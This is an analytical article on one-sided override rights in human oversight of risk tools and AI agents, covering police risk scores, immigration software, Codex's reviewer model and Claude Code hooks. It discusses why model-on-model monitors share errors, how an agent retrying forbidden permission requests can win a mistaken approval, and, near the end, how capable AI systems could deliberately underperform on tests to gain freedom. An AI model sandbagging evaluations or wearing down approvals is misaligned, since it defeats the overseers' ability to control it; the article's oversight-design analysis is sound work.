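# Asymmetric Override Rights in Human Oversight of Automated and Agentic Systems

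## What a one-sided override right is

An override changes or cancels a decision or recommendation made by a computer system, a rule or an earlier reviewer. An override right is one-sided when its holder may use it in only one direction, for example to make a decision stricter but not milder, or to grant a request but not refuse it. Police forces, immigration departments, social media companies and the makers of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision) all use such rights. The holder is usually a person but can also be an AI. The subject is part of the study of human oversight. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors an automated system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary, but the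 definition does not specify in which direction that person can change a decision.

Spanish police, for example, use a system called VioGén to estimate how likely a woman who has suffered gender-based violence is to suffer it again. An officer fills in a form and the system assigns one of four levels: low, medium, high or extreme. Suppose it assigns "medium". Under the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the interior ministry's current protocol, the officer may raise this to "high" if signs the form does not capture make this necessary to protect the woman. The protocol gives the officer no power to lower it to "low". The level comes down only when a later form produces a lower result.

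### Raising, lowering and referring

To raise a decision is to move it towards more intervention: protecting someone, detaining someone, recalling a patient for another test, removing a post, blocking an agent's action. To lower it is to move it towards less. On an ordered scale the rights then reduce to simple arithmetic. Write *s* for the level that the system computes and *h* for the level that the person would choose:

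- with a two-way override, the final level is *h*;
- with a raise-only right, it is max(*s*, *h*), so the system's output is a floor;
- with a lower-only right, it is min(*s*, *h*), so the system's output is a ceiling.

The officer's freedom therefore varies with the system's output. On the Spanish scale, an officer can choose among four outcomes when the system outputs "low" and three when it outputs "medium", but has no choice when it outputs "extreme".

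An evaluator can have good reasons to depart from a score in either direction. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, a study of a tool for assessing offenders, gives an example of each. An evaluator may want to raise a person's level because the tool does not cover something that drives the offending, or lower it because a person with a high score is physically incapacitated. Under a raise-only right, the evaluator can act on the missing risk factor but not on the incapacity.

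Referring, unlike overriding, passes a case to another decision-maker without changing it, as when a welfare system finds that someone's income records conflict with the declared income and sends the file to an official. A clerk who can only refer cases therefore has no override right. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications of language models, distinguishes the two powers. In it, an escalation pathway specifies triggers, named parties and response times, while override authority is the formal right to refuse, modify or replace an output.

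The word "escalate" blurs this because it has three meanings. In ordinary speech, to escalate a risk level is to raise it. The EDPS uses the word to mean referring, as when it describes systems that lack a mechanism to "escalate to a human". In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the documentation for a feature of the company's coding agent Codex, an "escalation request" is the agent's request to act outside its sandbox, the restricted set of files and network connections within which it works. Granting such a request lowers the decision, because blocking an action counts as more intervention than allowing it. A rule that lets staff or software "escalate" a case is unclear unless its author explains which of these it permits.

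### The parts of a design

The table below includes examples from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) and Claude Code. IRCC, Canada's immigration department, uses software to approve part of some applications, as described in its *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*. Claude Code is a coding agent from Anthropic, and its users can add "hooks", checks that run before the agent uses a tool.

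| Design | What the holder may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Raise-only person | Raise the computed level, never lower it | A Spanish officer changes "medium" to "high" |
| Lower-only person | Cancel an intervention, never start one | A moderator who sees only the posts that software has flagged clears one of them |
| AI that may grant but not refuse | Approve a case or refer it | A Canadian tool approves a routine applicant's eligibility and sends other files to an officer |
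| AI or other automatic check that may block but not permit | Stop an action, but not lift a rule against it | A Claude Code hook denies a command outright, while its "allow" leaves the user's deny rules in force |
| Unequal burden | Move the decision either way, one way at greater cost | Spanish police can raise a level on their own judgement, but to close a low-risk case they need contact with the victim, a fresh assessment and a written trail |

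A design with a one-sided override right often gives decision rights to more than one party. In the Canadian procedure for visitor records, the software's right is one-sided because it can only approve eligibility. An officer, whose right is not one-sided, then runs the security and criminal checks, makes the final decision and can overturn the software's approval.

The rules may forbid overrides in the closed direction or only make them harder. In Codex, a reviewer model, which is a separate AI, allows or blocks the agent's actions in place of a person. A user who disagrees with a denial can approve the action from a list of recent denials, but the approval covers only that exact action, for one retry. The retry goes back through the reviewer, which can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Overrides can also go from difficult to forbidden, or the reverse,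 without any change in the written rules. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, and advisers had the authority to override it. The EDPS reports that heavy workloads and unclear guidelines held them back, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. These obstacles applied to changes in either direction.

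A right can also be one-sided because its holder sees only some of the cases. The content moderators whom the EDPS describes review posts that software has already flagged. Even if they can remove posts as well as clear them, this process never shows them the harmful posts that the software missed. Similarly, the Codex reviewer evaluates only actions that would cross the sandbox boundary, so actions the agent may already take inside the sandbox run without review.

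The same feature is in dispute in Canada. Most of the decision-making tools in IRCC's *Uses of technology across the department* approve part of an application and then hand it to an officer, but two of them, for electronic travel authorizations and for emergency travel from Ukraine, make the final approval decision on some applications. Other tools only sort files. New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa* reports a study arguing that automated sorting shapes outcomes long before an officer signs a refusal, a view that immigration lawyers support from experience. IRCC holds that sorting by complexity and expertise does not influence officers' decisions, and that officers still approve most of the visitor-record applications that the tool passes to them. That figure does not really answer the objection that the same file might have a different outcome if it were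 sorted differently. Only a comparison of similar files that were sorted differently could settle the question.

The last part of a design is the default outcome, which applies if nobody acts. Whoever sets the default decides every case in which the holder of the override is too busy or too unsure to use it. If the Spanish officer does nothing, the computed level stands and the police must apply the protective measures that go with it. If no Canadian officer picks up a non-routine file, the applicant has no decision. After a denial in Codex, the agent must either find a materially safer way to proceed or stop and ask the user.

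### Who bears the harm

Whether a raise-only right is the cautious choice depends on who is harmed by each kind of mistake. A miss is a failure to intervene when someone needed it, and a false alarm is an intervention that nobody needed. The EDPS advises organisations to train operators to watch for misses or false alarms, depending on the setting. A bank that wrongly flags a payment as fraud annoys a customer, but a patient may die if a clinic overlooks her breast cancer.

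In the Spanish case, raising the level gives the woman more protection. The levels also impose controls on the man the police have identified as her aggressor. The Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad anticipates that the officers on the case will sometimes be unable to provide all the required measures, and when this happens they must alert whoever controls the resources. The ministry evidently considers the woman's added protection worth the burdens on the man and the police.

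In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), which sorted people into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. According to observers whom the EDPS cites, its scores guided decisions on whether to charge suspects or release them onto a rehabilitation programme. Here a higher risk level hurts the person being assessed. The same is true in community supervision, where *Risk Assessment Overrides* describes how a corrections officer can move a person whom the tool has classed as low risk to a higher level of supervision. If officers could only raise the level, a score that was too high would stand, and the person assessed would bear all the harm from the error. A defence lawyer would call a lower-only right the cautious design. Someone whom the suspect might later attack would probably disagree, and both would be using "cautious" correctly.

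Under the Canadian arrangement, the software cannot refuse an application, because a wrongful refusal harms the applicant. A wrongful admission may harm others, and for most applications an officer still does the checks meant to prevent that.

### Stop buttons and two-person rules

A stop button also works in one direction, but it acts on the system, while an override acts on the case. People easily confuse the two. The European Union's AI Act requires both abilities for high-risk systems. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on the legal side of oversight, lists the ability to disregard or override an output separately from the ability to stop the system. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) reproduces the Act's wording for the power over outputs, which is to "disregard, override or reverse" them.

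*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) gives an example in which an AI module evaluates applicants from transcripts, and the transcription goes wrong more often for some applicants than for others. The person handling a case can ignore the module and judge the applicant independently. A second layer of overseers, who watch the whole system, can stop the module. Stopping it protects later applicants from a bad evaluation, but someone still has to revisit the applicants the module has already marked down.

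A two-person rule is harder to tell apart from a one-sided right because it contains one. Either person can block the action alone, but both must agree for it to go ahead. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of the rule in computing. One of its eight design principles for protection mechanisms, "separation of privilege", recommends a lock that needs two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Its examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and the defence system that fires a nuclear weapon only if two people both give the correct command.

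A second key differs from an override in what happens if nobody acts. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) draws on Baum and Laux's distinction between a person whose contribution a process needs to produce any output and a person outside the process who can prevent, modify or override its output. The second key is a contribution of the first kind because nothing happens without it, whereas an override corrects something that would otherwise take effect. On Baum and Laux's account, only the corrective role is oversight proper, and a person who routinely approves every output provides no oversight.

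Some arrangements can be either an override or a two-person rule, depending on the default. Under what the EDPS calls the four-eyes principle, a second operator may review the first one's decision and confirm or challenge it. The second operator has an override if the decision takes effect unless they object, but the arrangement is a two-person rule if the decision needs their approval first. An approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse an agent's next action, works like a two-person rule because the action waits for that person's approval.

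### Fail-safe defaults

The idea that one direction should be easier than the other is an old one in computer security. Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's eight principles is "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to a suggestion by E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." Nobody has access by default, and the system specifies the conditions for granting it. The alternative is to give everyone access and list the exceptions.

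They argue that an error in a mechanism that grants permission tends to refuse someone who should have got in, which people detect quickly. If the mechanism instead works by excluding people, an error tends to admit someone who should have stayed out, and in normal use nobody may notice. Today's coding agents extend the preference from defaults to conflicts between rules. In Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, a deny rule overrides every allow rule, however specific.

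Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles*, a later review of the list, illustrates fail-safe defaults with a shop's emergency exit. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency. The door keeps thieves out but lets people escape a fire, so even in this example, whether open or shut is the safe position depends on whom the designer has in mind.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings, not absolute rules, and they counted the unauthorized denial of use among the three kinds of security violation. They treated wrongful refusal as a harm, but one that is easy to detect, since a user locked out of a file complains within minutes. That assumption may fail outside computing. The police may well find out if a suspect they released on too low a risk score attacks someone. But a suspect they hold on too high a score cannot prove that release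 would have gone well, so mistakes on the supposedly safe side stay hidden.

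## How one-sided overrides change the errors

When the only choices are to intervene or leave a case alone, a one-sided override right amounts to an OR rule or an AND rule. With a raise-only reviewer, a case leads to intervention if either the tool or the reviewer flags it (OR). With a lower-only reviewer, it leads to intervention only if both flag it (AND).

Doctors combine diagnostic tests in the same two ways. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) calls the OR rule "believe the positive", because one positive result is enough for a diagnosis, and the AND rule "believe the negative", because one negative result is enough to prevent one.

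Two numbers describe the accuracy of a tool or a reviewer. Sensitivity is the share of dangerous cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of harmless cases that it leaves alone. Suppose that the errors are independent, so that among dangerous cases, and likewise among harmless ones, a mistake by the tool makes a mistake by the reviewer neither more nor less likely. With a raise-only reviewer, a dangerous case then slips through only if both miss it, and a harmless case escapes intervention only if both leave it alone. If the tool has sensitivity *a* and specificity *b*, and the reviewer has sensitivity *c* and specificity *d*, the combined figures are:

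- raise-only: sensitivity 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *c*), specificity *b* × *d*;
- lower-only: sensitivity *a* × *c*, specificity 1 − (1 − *b*)(1 − *d*).

*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* gives the same formulas for a clinic that runs a second test only on patients who tested negative (the raise-only case) or only on those who tested positive (the lower-only case).

### A worked example

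Take 1,000 cases, of which 100 are dangerous. The tool has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.90. The reviewer, who judges each case without seeing the tool's output, has a sensitivity of 0.60 and the same specificity of 0.90. Their judgements divide the cases as follows:

| Who flags the case | Dangerous cases | Harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 48 | 9 |
| Only the tool | 32 | 81 |
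| Only the reviewer | 12 | 81 |
| Neither | 8 | 729 |

Each design is a choice about which of these rows lead to an intervention:

| Design | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 80 | 20 | 90 |
| Raise-only reviewer | 92 | 8 | 171 |
| Lower-only reviewer | 48 | 52 | 9 |
| Two-way override, with the reviewer always following their own judgement | 60 | 40 | 90 |

A raise-only reviewer can't reduce the number of dangerous cases caught, however poor their judgement. A reviewer who tossed a coin for each case would increase that number from 80 to 90, but would also increase false alarms from 90 to 495. An agency therefore can't show that its reviewers have good judgement by reporting only how many dangerous cases they added to the tool's list. The same is true of reporting only how many false alarms lower-only reviewers removed.

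### What a miss has to cost

Suppose one miss does as much harm as *r* false alarms. Adding a raise-only reviewer to the tool prevents 12 misses but creates 81 false alarms, so it reduces total harm only if *r* is above 6.75 (81/12). Adding a lower-only reviewer removes 81 false alarms but adds 32 misses, so it reduces total harm only if *r* is below about 2.5 (81/32).

When a miss is between 2.5 and 6.75 times as bad as a false alarm, the tool does better alone than with either one-sided reviewer. If a miss is four times as bad, the errors of the tool alone are as bad as 170 false alarms, compared with 203 with a raise-only reviewer and 217 with a lower-only one. Adding a one-sided reviewer as a seemingly harmless precaution can therefore make the total worse.

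The same break-even points follow from the probability that a case is dangerous. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) derives the usual rule for a decision with two kinds of error, using the example of a manager who hires an applicant if the probability that the applicant is good exceeds a threshold set by the costs of the two errors. For interventions, the threshold is 1/(1 + *r*). Among cases that only the reviewer flags, 12 in 93 (13%) are dangerous, compared with 32 in 113 (28%) among cases that only the tool flags. Raising therefore makes sense if the threshold is below 13%, and lowering makes sense if it is above 28%.

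The tool alone does best in the middle range because it is more accurate than the reviewer. If their accuracies were swapped, a raise-only right would beat the tool alone above 2.5, and a lower-only right would beat it below 6.75. Between those figures, a two-way override would do better than either. Above 6.75 the raise-only right would do best, and below 2.5, including when the two errors are equally serious, the lower-only right would. Allowing overrides in only one direction can therefore work better than allowing both, even when the reviewer is more accurate than the tool.

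The break-even points also depend on how rare dangerous cases are. If only 10 of the 1,000 cases were dangerous, a miss would have to be more than 74 times as harmful as a false alarm to justify a raise-only reviewer of the same accuracy. A lower-only reviewer would be justified if a miss were less than about 28 times as harmful. An agency that copies a raise-only rule from a high-risk caseload to the general population may find that the rule no longer does more good than harm.

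### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Sah and Stiglitz (1986) developed the general theory of such arrangements for economic organisations in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*. They asked how an organisation's structure combines the errors of its members, who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. They compared a polyarchy, which resembles a market, with a hierarchy, which resembles a bureaucracy. In a polyarchy, a project that one firm rejects can go to another, so it needs only one approval. In a hierarchy, a lower bureau forwards only the projects it approves to a higher one, so a project needs approval from both.

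Sah and Stiglitz (1985) give the formulas in a version they circulated a year earlier. If each firm or bureau accepts a project with probability *p*, a polyarchy accepts it with probability *p*(2 − *p*) and a hierarchy with probability *p*². The polyarchy therefore accepts more of both the good and the bad projects. If accepting a project stands for intervening in a case, the polyarchy corresponds to the raise-only design and the hierarchy to the lower-only one.

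They explain which structure is better by looking at projects that get what they call mixed reviews, where one evaluator likes the project and the other doesn't. Both structures treat all other projects the same way, accepting those that both evaluators like and rejecting those that both dislike. A polyarchy is therefore better if the projects with mixed reviews are profitable on average, and a hierarchy is better if they are not. Because the two evaluators in the model are equally accurate, it doesn't matter which of them liked the project. The model therefore has a single break-even point, with no middle range in which one evaluator alone would do best. That range appears only when one evaluator is more accurate than the other, as is usually the case with a tool and its reviewer.

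Whether a set of checks resembles a hierarchy or a polyarchy depends on whether the analyst treats blocking or permission as acceptance, so the labels are easy to reverse. Sah and Stiglitz show that a polyarchy in which either member can accept a project is equivalent to a hierarchy in which a project goes ahead unless both members veto it. Similarly, when any one of several checks can stop a coding agent's command, the checks form an OR rule for blocking and an AND rule for permission.

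Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, extended the analysis to committees of *n* people that accept a project if at least *k* of them approve. Their model combines the rarity of good projects and the stakes into a single number. If that number favours neither accepting nor rejecting, and each member is as likely to reject a good project as to accept a bad one, a simple majority is the best rule. Requiring just one approval, or requiring all of them, is best only in more extreme cases. A later note, *The robustness of optimal organizational architectures*, concludes that organisations that use hierarchies and polyarchies usually settle for a suboptimal rule.

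One alternative is to refer disagreements to someone else instead of deciding beforehand who wins them. In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) studied a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately and a second person decides if they disagree. On six existing datasets, including skin cancer diagnosis and predictions of rearrest, the procedure was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote of three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgements.

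In the worked example, a second reviewer as accurate as the first would settle 206 disagreements. This procedure would catch about 74 dangerous cases with only 25 false alarms. Its errors would do the least total harm of all the designs here if a miss is between about 0.6 and 8.3 times as bad as a false alarm. The comparison leaves out the effort of the 206 extra reviews. It also assumes that the two reviewers err independently, which is optimistic, because Berger and colleagues note that human decisions tend to correlate more with one another than with a machine's.

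### When the errors are shared

Sah and Stiglitz also assumed independent errors, and this assumption matters most for one-sided rights. A raise-only reviewer helps only by catching what the tool missed, but cases that are hard for a tool are often hard for people too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives the example of mammography, where lesions that radiologists find difficult to diagnose are also difficult for AI.

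Suppose the tool's and reviewer's judgements have a correlation of 0.4 among both dangerous and harmless cases. With the correction from Fanshawe and colleagues, a raise-only reviewer brings the number of dangerous cases caught to 84 instead of 92, with 139 false alarms. A lower-only reviewer leaves 56 caught and 41 false alarms. Each right changes fewer outcomes because the reviewer now repeats more of the tool's judgements, but the two break-even points move further apart. The raise-only right is worthwhile only if a miss is more than about 11.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and the lower-only right only if a miss is less than about 2.0 times as bad.

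*Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* reports, from a textbook by Pepe, limits on how bad the closed side can get, whatever the correlation. Under the OR rule, the false alarm rate cannot exceed the sum of the two separate rates, which in the example means at most 180 false alarms. Under the AND rule, sensitivity cannot fall below the sum of the two sensitivities minus one, so at least 40 dangerous cases are still caught with a lower-only reviewer.

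Fanshawe and colleagues also show that calculated results can differ widely from observed ones, using records of 1,309 patients who took a stool test for bowel cancer twice. The first test detected 9 of the 10 cancers. If the errors were independent, the OR rule should have increased sensitivity from 90% to 99%, but the second test missed the same cancer as the first, so sensitivity stayed at 90%. The second test also added 48 false positives. With only ten cancers, the sensitivity estimate is very uncertain, and shared errors are most likely when the same test is repeated.

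People and AI models seem to share fewer errors than models share with each other. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) measured an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models and 0.60 between two models, Sonnet and Gemini. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), which tested judgements about whether images offered as legal evidence were synthetic, found correlations of 0.26 to 0.34 between people and models and 0.66 to 0.84 among four models. These figures pool all the items, so they are not exactly the correlations used in the formulas, but they suggest that a reviewer model will catch fewer of another model's misses than an equally accurate person would. Better models may not solve this, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more correlated errors.

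In the extreme case, the reviewer is a copy of the system under review. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026) analyzes 174,384 votes from 28 language models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. Repeated samples from the same model had almost perfectly correlated errors. The paper also proves that as the correlation approaches one, any rule for combining the votes gives the same result as a single vote. A second copy with a veto therefore adds almost no protection.

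### What the reviewer knows and when they act

The worked example also assumes that the reviewer acts on every disagreement, but most people override only some of the time. A raise-only right helps if the ratio of wrong raises to correct ones is lower than *r*. Suppose the reviewer raised only 18 of the cases that the tool had passed, and 6 of those 18 were dangerous. The right would then help if a miss were more than twice as bad as a false alarm, rather than 6.75 times as bad. But this reviewer would leave 14 dangerous cases undetected instead of 8, so the reviewer who raises freely is still better if a miss is more than 11.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

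Reviewers are most likely to be right when they have information that the tool lacks. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) discusses "broken leg" cases, relatively uncommon cases in which a person correctly spots an algorithm's error. The name comes from an example by the psychologist Paul Meehl, in which a formula predicts that someone will go to the cinema but doesn't account for the leg that person has just broken.

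The information that overseers have and the system lacks often supports changes in one direction, and the override right should then allow changes in that direction. A right only to raise the assessed risk suits police officers who mostly hear of threats that the form does not cover, but not supervisors who mostly learn that an offender has become too ill to reoffend.

In an online experiment, McLaughlin and Spiess asked people to make 25 hiring decisions and varied which algorithm advised them. People did best with an algorithm designed on the assumption that they would follow it only when they were uncertain. With its help, they did better than both unassisted people and any algorithm on its own. Participants could accept or reject the advice in either direction, so the experiment supports selective reliance but doesn't show that a one-sided right would produce it.

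Reviewers can also mistake old information for new. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models people who treat an AI's recommendation as independent of their own evidence when both rest partly on the same facts. When the overlap is moderate, these people make worse decisions with a weak AI than with no AI. An officer makes this mistake by raising a level because of an old conviction that the form has already counted, and under a raise-only right nobody can reverse the increase by hand.

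Reviewers should also consider which cases reach them. In the example, 20 of the 830 cases that the tool passes are dangerous, or 2.4%, compared with 10% of all cases. A raise-only reviewer who knows this needs stronger evidence to flag a case than someone reviewing unscreened cases. A lower-only reviewer sees 170 cases, nearly half of them dangerous, and should hesitate to dismiss one. Sah and Stiglitz found this effect in their 1985 version. Firms in a polyarchy set a higher bar than bureaus in a hierarchy because they know that others have already rejected some of the projects they see and that nobody will recheck what they accept. Once members adjust their standards, the polyarchy does not necessarily accept more good projects.

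### Limited capacity

So far, we have assumed no limit on the number of interventions. The tool alone flags 170 cases, and the raise-only design flags 263. If there are places for only 170, and staff fill them from the longer list at random, they reach about 59 dangerous cases, fewer than the 80 they would have reached without the reviewer. They can avoid this by ranking the cases that both flagged first, then those that only the tool flagged, then those that only the reviewer flagged. But the first two groups are the tool's original 170 cases, which fill every place, so the reviewer's raises would add nothing. Sah and Stiglitz reached a similar conclusion for a fixed number of projects. A polyarchy then has to apply stricter standards than a hierarchy, and the better structure is the one more likely to accept good projects.

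Reviewers also have limited time. To use a raise-only right fully, a reviewer must examine all 830 cases that the tool passed, and will find about one missed danger per 69 files. A lower-only reviewer examines 170 files and corrects a false alarm in almost half of them. This difference in workload may explain some lower-only designs better than any view about how harmful each kind of error is.

### Drift under repeated review

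Many systems review a case repeatedly, so under a one-sided override right, mistaken changes in the permitted direction accumulate. Suppose a case belongs at the lower level throughout, each review has a 5% chance of raising it by mistake, and nobody can lower it. The chance that it is still at the right level after *n* reviews is 0.95ⁿ. After ten reviews this is 60%, so about 40% of such cases are too high. On a scale with several levels, about 9% would have been raised by mistake at least twice.

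A way to lower levels, even an unreliable one, greatly reduces the share of cases at too high a level. If each review also had a 50% chance of correcting an earlier mistaken raise, that share would settle at about 9%. The later form in the Spanish protocol provides a way to lower levels.

The 40% figure assumes that errors are independent from one review to the next. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, separates an evaluator's bias, which is constant across judgements, from noise, which varies. If the same officer reviews every case ten times and bias causes all the errors, the officer wrongly raises 5% of cases at the first review and no others later. Rotating staff would bring the total closer to 40%, although colleagues with the same training will share some biases. Bringing in new reviewers, which is the usual advice, therefore speeds up the drift if they can only raise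 cases.

With lower-only rights, errors accumulate in the opposite direction. Suppose an AI agent can ask for a forbidden permission ten times, with a 5% chance each time that a person grants it by mistake. The agent also has a 40% chance of getting the permission, and one mistaken approval may be enough to cause the damage.

### Who sets the cost of a miss

These calculations cannot supply *r*, but it mattered more than the correlations in Li and Hai's tests, which compared majority voting with rules chosen to fit the relative severity of the two errors. Accounting for severity produced 82% of the total reduction in loss, and modelling the correlations as well produced the other 18%. On the four language-model benchmarks tested, an organisation that could study only one of these would have done better to study the severity of the errors.

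An exact figure is often unnecessary. Li and Hai suggest finding the range of weights on the two errors for which a rule remains best. In the worked example, anyone who prefers a raise-only reviewer to the tool alone must think that missing one dangerous case is worse than 6.75 false alarms. A ministry may well think so when a miss means a murder and a false alarm means an extra police visit. That view would be much harder to defend if a false alarm meant months in jail.

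Developers and reviewers each set a ratio, whether or not they write it down. A developer does so by choosing the score at which the tool flags a case, and a reviewer by deciding how much doubt justifies an override. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a decision-maker whose aims differ from the designer's, and that difference is one reason to restrict the reviewer. An officer who expects blame for a murder but not for a needless restriction will act as if *r* were very high. A raise-only right does not restrain that officer, though it does stop a colleague who takes danger too lightly from lowering the tool's risk rating.

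A public body that answers both to the people who need protection and to those harmed by false alarms should decide how many needless detentions are worth one prevented attack. It should publish that ratio along with the error rates used to justify the design. Developers and reviewers can provide the error rates, but they have no special authority to set the ratio.

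## Formal permission and actual authority

A reviewer may have the right to override a system and still leave almost all its decisions unchanged. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this can happen between a boss and a subordinate even if neither is lazy or careless. They call the right to decide "formal authority" and effective control over decisions "real authority".

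In the model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects that look alike until someone investigates them. Some would do serious damage, so neither wants to pick one blindly. The boss finds out what the projects are worth with probability *p*, and the subordinate with probability *q*. If the boss finds out, she picks her favourite, whatever the subordinate proposes. If only the subordinate finds out, he proposes his favourite and she accepts it, because it probably does her some good and she knows of no better one. The subordinate therefore has real authority with probability (1 − *p*) × *q*.

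Suppose the boss understands 20% of cases and the subordinate 90%. She makes her own choice in the 20% she understands and approves his proposal in the 72% that only he understands. If they prefer the same option 70% of the time, she approves something other than her own preferred option in about 22% of all cases, even though each approval is reasonable given what she knows.

Better advice weakens her control further. Her gain from investigating is proportional to 1 − *kq*, where *k* measures how well his favourite serves her interests. With *k* at 0.7 and *q* at 0.9, this factor is 0.37. If both rise to 0.95, it falls to about 0.10. An overseer therefore has good reason to check a tool less as it improves. Overload and urgency also discourage checking by making it harder.

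In Aghion and Tirole's model, a boss who loses some control gets more initiative from subordinates, because they expect less interference. A risk tool computes the same score however often officers overrule it, so an agency that loses control to the software it oversees gains no initiative in return.

*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction to AI. A system that proposes the options and frames their trade-offs can acquire real authority while managers keep the formal right to sign off. According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is meaningful only if the person can inspect the evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation or refer it. The paper adds that explanations and confidence scores have not reliably improved joint performance, which counts against the EDPS's recommendation to use confidence scores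 to help operators.

A formal right can still be useful to someone who knows little. Aghion and Tirole point out that an uninformed boss can refuse to sign until the subordinate rules out the harmful project, provided she can verify the evidence. Similarly, the user of a coding agent could refuse a deletion until the agent shows that a backup exists, rather than just saying so.

They also consider a boss who lets the subordinate act first and can later reverse the decision at a cost. She reverses only the decisions that harm her by more than the reversal costs, so smaller mistakes stand. Overrides after the fact probably work the same way.

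### Setting limits in advance

A boss who can predict which way a subordinate will err can limit his choices beforehand instead of catching each error. Amador and Bagwell (2013), in *The Theory of Optimal Delegation with an Application to Tariff Caps*, credit Bengt Holmström with first defining this problem, in 1977. The agent knows more about each case than the principal does but is biased, and she can't correct the bias with payments. She chooses a set of permitted actions, and he picks one of them. A larger set lets him use more of his knowledge but also lets him act more on his bias.

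*Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the standard version of the delegation problem to Holmström and to Melumad and Shibano (1991). In this version, the right action in each case is a number θ that only the agent observes. The principal's loss is the squared distance between θ and the action taken. The agent prefers θ + *b*, so he aims too high if *b* is positive and too low if it is negative.

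Under a ceiling *c*, an agent who aims too high chooses θ + *b* or *c*, whichever is smaller. The best ceiling satisfies

*c* = mean(θ | θ + *b* ≥ *c*).

The ceiling should equal the average right action among the cases where it limits the agent. If that average is above the ceiling, the principal should raise the ceiling, and if it is below, she should lower it. For an agent who aims too low, the best floor *f* satisfies the corresponding condition, *f* = mean(θ | θ + *b* ≤ *f*).

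*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) shows that the best ceiling is 1 − *b* if θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. A more biased agent should therefore have a lower ceiling. Once *b* reaches one half, the principal gains nothing from the agent's knowledge and does just as well by fixing one action for every case.

A single ceiling or floor is not always the best design. Alonso and Matouschek (2008) show in *Optimal delegation* that permitting one unbroken range of actions is optimal when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. He et al. drop the assumption that the principal knows how often different cases arise, and judge each rule by its worst result. Under these conditions, a fixed ceiling does not benefit the principal. Their best rule offers a default action, forbids actions just above it, and permits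 a higher range whose limits vary at random. The result depends on this randomness, which makes the rule hard to use in policing, where officers need to know their powers.

### Limiting a person

A raise-only right sets a floor that moves with the tool's output. Suppose a tool scores a case at 50 on a 100-point scale of intervention, and the right level is equally likely to be anywhere from 30 to 70. The officer knows the right level but prefers one 10 points lower, perhaps because protective measures take up colleagues' time. By the condition above, the best floor is 40.

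| Arrangement | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Tool alone, always 50 | 133 |
| Two-way override | 100 |
| Raise-only right, floor at 50 | 100 |
| Floor at 40 | 67 |

The raise-only right does no better here than a two-way override. It would do better if the officer were more than 10 points too lenient, and worse if less. The best arrangement lets the officer lower the score by up to 10 points. A floor at the tool's output would be best only for an officer who was 20 points too lenient, and that officer would never raise a score. Raise-only rules make more sense if the tool tends to score too low, because the floor is then already below the score that is probably right.

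An agency that limits its officers in only one direction should also have evidence that they err in that direction. Laussel and Long (2019) consider voters who write a constitution for a future politician whose preferred policy they do not know. The voters do best by setting both a floor and a ceiling on the politician's choice of policy.

A principal can make an action laborious instead of forbidding it. Amador and Bagwell allow for "exceptional" actions that the agent may take only after a wasteful administrative procedure, so these actions carry a burden that others don't. They apply this to trade agreements and find conditions under which a tariff cap without such a procedure is optimal. Governments may then set tariffs below the cap but never above it. The procedure takes effort whenever somebody uses it, so it isn't automatically better than a flat prohibition.

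### Limiting a machine

Bergemann and colleagues treat an AI system as the biased agent. The ceiling represents a limit on its spending, its tools or its authority to act. Its developers do not know its bias exactly, but if the bias is never too large, the best ceiling is 1 − √(*m*² + *v*), where *m* is the average bias they expect and *v* is the variance around it. An AI with a known bias of 0.25 would get a ceiling of 0.75, and so would an AI with an expected bias of only 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.15. Uncertainty about a system is therefore a reason to restrict it, even if it seems well behaved on average.

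A developer can test each AI system before setting a limit on its freedom, but a capable system can deliberately underperform, while a weak one cannot fake ability. If more capable systems are also more biased, the developer would want to restrict them more, so they could gain freedom by scoring badly. Testing is then useless, and the best policy is to set the same limit for every system. If more capable systems are less biased, the developer can give more freedom to those that score well. No system then gains by hiding its ability, and testing works as well as full knowledge of each system's ability.

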